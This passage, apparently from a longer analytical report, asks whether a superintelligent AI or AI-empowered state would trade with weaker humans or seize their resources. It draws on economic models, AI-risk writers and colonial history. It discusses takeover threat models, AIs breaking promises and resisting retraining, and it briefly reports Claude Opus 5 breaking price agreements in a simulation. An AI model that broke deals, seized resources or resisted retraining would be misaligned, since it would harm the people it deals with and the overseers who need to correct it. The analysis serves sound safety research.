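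A laggard that waits loses bargaining power as it becomes clearer who will win, but it also learns more about what the terms mean, so it is less likely to agree to something ruinous. Suppose a deal signed today is worth 40 but has a 20% chance of containing a clause that would reduce its value by 100, so it is worth 20 on average. A year of study would cut that chance to 5%. If the leader would still offer a deal worth 30 by then, before accounting for that risk, the deal would be worth 25 on average and the laggard should wait. If the leader would offer only 15, the deal would be worth 10 on average and the laggard should sign now.

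Forethought favours allowing some early deals, with limits on how much anyone can lose. For deals between individuals, it suggests letting people commit no more than, for example, 10% of their future resources, or cancelling a deal if an AI system that both sides trust later finds that one side badly misjudged the terms. A state could use the same cap, which would protect it even if nobody enforced the right to cancel. It could sign early on broad shares of future wealth, where not knowing who will win makes a good price possible, and put off any term that would give up its army, its courts or its ability to build AI.

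## Whether a far stronger party still has reason to trade

Every safeguard discussed so far depends on the weaker side having something it can withhold. In the extreme case it has nothing to withhold, because the stronger side could take whatever it wants, and the weaker side keeps only what the stronger side prefers to leave it. The stronger side might be a state whose superintelligent AI can disable any opposing army, or an AI system acting for itself.

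### Comparative advantage and its limit

A common reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively good at.

In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes one video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, which would have taken the person 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

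But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used on one. Trading saves it 10 joules, while seizing the person's energy would gain it 10,000. Comparative advantage explains why the AI does better by trading than by not trading, but it assumes that both sides keep what they own, so it doesn't show that trading is better for the AI than seizing the energy.

A stronger party's willingness to trade does not guarantee the weaker party a living. Suppose an AI can make a video with the energy it needs to make four hamburgers. It would never pay more than four hamburgers for a video, so someone who can make one video a day but needs six hamburgers a day to live cannot survive by selling videos. Someone who owns 10,000 joules of energy a day could instead sell it for up to 2,000 hamburgers. A very efficient AI therefore makes people's property worth far more than their work. That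 would make owners rich if the AI respects property, but it also gives the AI more reason to steal.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers with horses, which people still keep, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and raise their productivity by trading with it. This reply is a forecast about what people will still be good at. It may be right for a long time, but it does not follow from comparative advantage.

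Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that having the rest of the Sun's light would not lead a superintelligence to spare the roughly one part in 2.2 billion that reaches Earth. He compares expecting it to do so with expecting a man who has $170 billion to hand over $77. People could trade for the sunlight only if they could use it to make something the AI values more than what it could make with the same light.

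### Thompson's four stages

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks when an AI that cares nothing about people would benefit from stealing from them. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson weakens the people's position in four stages.

In the first stage, people can punish theft. If losing the zinc would cost them 50, and recovering it and punishing the AI would cost only 30, they will do both. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If recovery and punishment would cost 70, they will do neither, so the AI steals the zinc.

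In the second stage, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas and people can move some of their production there. Thompson borrows this idea from Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that towns compete for residents who can move wherever the taxes and services suit them. Suppose an AI could either take 40 every year or seize 100 this year and only 10 a year afterward, because so many people would leave. If it values next year at 90% of this one, seizing 100 now is worth 190 in total and taking 40 a year is worth 400. Taking 40 a year is better for the AI as long as it values next year at more than two-thirds of this year. Thompson assumes that the rival AIs would take less from newcomers, so this protection disappears if the AIs agree not to compete.

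In the third stage, one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. Thompson bases this stage on Mancur Olson's 1993 account of how bandits become kings. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a bandit who settles in one place does better to tax people and leave them a reason to keep working. The calculation is the same as before, except that people who lose everything produce less instead of leaving. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He thinks an AI that enslaved people would, by the same logic, feed and educate them if that raised their output.

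In the last stage, the AI has no lasting interest in the people it meets, perhaps because other AIs could take them over at any time. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's 2007 study of precolonial west central Africa, where armed travelling traders could easily rob the communities that produced ivory, rubber and wax. Those communities kept little worth stealing, and the traders paid them in advance for goods the communities had yet to produce. An AI likewise cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If people produce only enough to live on, an AI that wants more has to pay first. In the model, it does so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Otherwise it ignores them, and they stay poor.

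Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

The model also needs a fourth assumption, that the AI gains more from people's output than it would from using their land and energy itself. Suppose the AI in the third stage can either take 40 a year in tax or spend 300 once to replace people with machines that yield 60 a year. The table shows the total value of each choice to the AI.

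| Value of next year compared with this one | Taxing people | Replacing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 400 | 300 |
| 95% | 800 | 900 |

If an AI can take what it wants from people, patience gives it a reason not to ruin them while they are a good source of income. But if it can invest in a better source, patience makes it more likely to replace them. Sugar planters in the Caribbean often worked enslaved people to death while the Atlantic slave trade kept replacements cheap.

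Thompson defends the assumption that a far stronger party still has reason to trade by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. He suggests that people could pay an AI that needs nothing from them to limit side effects such as pollution, but such an AI may not want anything they could offer.

### Why an AI might not keep a bargain

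Thompson's AI leaves people alone because it keeps gaining from them. A bargain made before the AI becomes so strong is different, because the AI later has to give something in return for what it has already received. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider such a deal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the deal, people who could still shut down a young AI let it grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe's resources.

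Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the deal. They think people keep promises even when cheating would benefit them because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an instinct for exactly when cheating is safe. Training an AI is a different process and probably would not produce the same dislike. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its side of the deal, since nobody could punish it.

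The AI also could not solve the problem by sincerely binding itself, because people could not tell whether the commitment would survive as it grew more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it does not. The buyer should pay only if the car has more than an 80% chance of running, and an honest seller's word does not help if a dishonest seller would say the same. The AI may also be wrong about what it will later want, much as a four-year-old cannot make promises for the adult they will become.

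Two superintelligences might manage better. In 2014 the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work published a study of simple programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and two FairBots always cooperate. People cannot read an AI's mind this way, let alone that of its future successor.

The argument about verification is stronger than the one about honour, because it holds even if many AIs would keep their word. The argument about honour depends on how training works, and developers train current models on human writing and reward them for honesty. That training has limits. Claude Opus 5, for example, broke price agreements in the vending-machine simulation. If the stronger side is a state, its leaders do have a human sense of honour, but there may be no one able to punish them either, and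 their successors may not feel bound.

### The fear of being next

A superintelligence that does not fear people may still fear other AIs. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) argues that this fear would protect people even if their work became worthless. By analogy, the other 49 American states could amend the constitution to take Alaskans' property, worth roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

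Suppose ten AIs each own 9% of the world's wealth and people own the remaining 10%. If the AIs stole the people's share and split it evenly, each would have 10% instead of 9%. The theft would be a bad bargain for an AI if it added more than a 10% chance that the AI would later lose everything in the same way.

The added risk could be much smaller than that if everyone sees a clear line between the victims and the rest. American settlers took Native land for more than a century while their own land titles stayed fairly secure. Assadi recognises this danger and argues that a mixed economy, in which many kinds of AI work alongside people, would make the line less clear. Owning property would also give AIs a stake in the rules. The argument fails if a single AI overtakes everyone else quickly, since it would have no other AI to fear. Assadi put the chance of such a jump through better software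 alone at 5–10%.

### Contracts with an AI

Assadi builds on Salib and Goldstein's proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. At present, the company that owns an AI may delete it or take anything it earns, so an AI with its own goals has little to lose by rebelling.

The proposal is for people and AIs to make many small deals, such as trading some computing time for a new vaccine. A court can enforce each of these deals, and it can penalize an AI by taking property the AI has built up. The proposal does not include a peace treaty, because no court could enforce one after either side had destroyed the other.

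In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gains 5,000, but trade then ends for good. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each honest exchange earns each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges, trading has earned more than a successful surprise attack. The model values later gains as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed.

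Discounting can stop the value of trade from ever catching up with the gains from conflict. If an AI values each year 5% less than the one before, ten exchanges a year are worth less than 600 to it in total, however long they continue. Ten thousand exchanges a year would be worth almost 600,000. Peace therefore depends on a large, steady volume of trade, which requires people to have plenty to sell.

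Trust matters too, because a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI should trade when it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that people will do the same. Legal rights could raise that expectation, but they can fail when a government refuses to enforce them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

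Salib and Goldstein would withhold from AIs some rights that people have, including the right to reproduce without oversight, because an AI could copy itself until it no longer needed to cooperate. They also accept that an AI would have no reason to trade if it could win a conflict without losing anything and do everything it wants without help.

### Motives other than gain

A superintelligence might spare people because it cares about them slightly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very weak preference of this kind could be enough, since keeping people alive would take such a small part of its resources.

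Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could easily spare the resources for this, but he disputes that it would want to. He and Soares also think that a distorted version of kindness might not help, because free and healthy people are unlikely to be the best way to satisfy it. For instance, an AI that likes hearing people say they are happy might prefer to build something that says so more often.

### British settlement in Australia

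When Britain founded a colony at Sydney in 1788, the British government told the first governor to treat the Aboriginal people with kindness, but it made no treaty with them. Wool soon became the colony's main export. Producing it took a lot of grassland and few workers, and convicts from Britain did much of the work. The land was therefore worth far more to the settlers than anything else its Aboriginal owners could sell them.

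In 1835 the settler John Batman claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres near what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal elders, for blankets, tools, flour and a yearly payment. The governor declared the purchase void because, in his view, the land already belonged to the Crown. Estimates of the Aboriginal population in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than a million. By 1900 the population was around 100,000. Disease was the leading cause of death, but settlers also killed many thousands.

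Sympathy in London did not prevent this. In 1838 the colony hanged seven men for their part in the massacre of at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek, but killings continued elsewhere and settlers took more care to hide them. Most of those who objected were far from the frontier, where settlers were gaining from the land.

In northern Australia, settlers also seized land by force, but their cattle stations then relied on Aboriginal stockmen, because few other people would work there for wages paid largely in food and clothing. After an equal-pay ruling for Aboriginal stockmen took effect in 1968, many owners replaced them with fences, vehicles and helicopters, and whole families had to leave. By then Aboriginal Australians had the vote and access to welfare payments, so losing their value as workers was less dangerous than it would have been a century earlier.

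Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of a stronger party benefiting from taking everything. When settlers arrived in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. By the mid-1830s, the government had moved about 200 survivors to a smaller island. Assadi says the British could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to speak for them. But the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with many of the survivors and persuaded them to leave their land, apparently by promising that they could return.

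Other conquerors held back for longer. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, describes how some Mongols wanted to kill the people of conquered northern China and turn their fields into pasture, but the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the ruler to tax them instead. In 1840, Britain signed a treaty with Māori chiefs in New Zealand, whose people had muskets, vastly outnumbered the settlers and grew much of the settlers' food.

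| Weaker side | What the stronger side needed from it | What changed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aboriginal people in the south-east | Little except land | Nothing | Seizure without a treaty |
| Aboriginal people in the north | Cattle workers | Equal pay and machines in the 1960s | Evictions, but with legal rights and welfare |
| Māori | Food and peace | Settlers outnumbered them by about 1860 | War and the loss of over a million hectares |
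| Cherokee | Allies against Britain and other Native nations | Britain made peace in 1815 | Expulsion in 1838–39 |
| Northern Chinese | Taxes | The need lasted | Heavy taxation |

The Cherokee had fought on Jackson's side in 1814, and many had taken up American-style farming, as President Thomas Jefferson had earlier urged. Assadi argues that expelling them was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave other Native nations less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. That may be true, but the settlers who got the Cherokee land did not have to pay for those wars. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such settlers as playing the last round of a game, when nobody is left who could make them regret cheating.

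These cases fit Olson's and Thompson's logic while the stronger side needed labour, food, taxes or allies, and fit Yudkowsky and Soares's better once it needed only land. But conquerors did not always take everything they could, and in northern Australia the law had changed before the workers lost their value. People remember these five cases for their outcomes, so the cases cannot show how often stronger parties hold back.

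### Whether human output stays worth having

Whether a far stronger AI has reason to trade with people depends partly on what it is short of. Salib and Goldstein point out that people need energy but not computer chips. An AI with plenty of energy but too few chips could pay people to do work that would otherwise use up its computing time, such as maintaining its servers. An AI short of energy would want the energy that keeps people alive.

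A person uses about 100 watts of food energy. Crops turn roughly 1% of sunlight into food, so growing that much takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land could produce about 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run one or two leading AI chips. Once those chips and some robots can do more work than the person the land would feed, an AI that is short of energy gains more by using the land for solar panels than by leaving it to a farmer.

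Chips seem likely to be a tighter limit than energy or land at first, because building factories takes years and people run the existing ones. That gives people bargaining power early on. Over a longer period, energy and land are more likely to be scarce, because more chip factories can be built but the amount of sunlight reaching Earth is fixed. People could still have something to trade if AIs wanted something only people can provide, such as human company, but nobody knows whether they would.

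A state with superintelligent AI could likewise stop needing other countries' workers, though its own citizens might object to robbing them. If the stronger side is an AI that no longer needs people, their safety depends on whether other AIs would punish theft and whether the AI cares what happens to people. Developers can influence both by avoiding a world with a single dominant AI and by learning to check what their systems value. They have to do this while they can still retrain those systems, because such an AI, once superintelligent, has little reason to allow more retraining.
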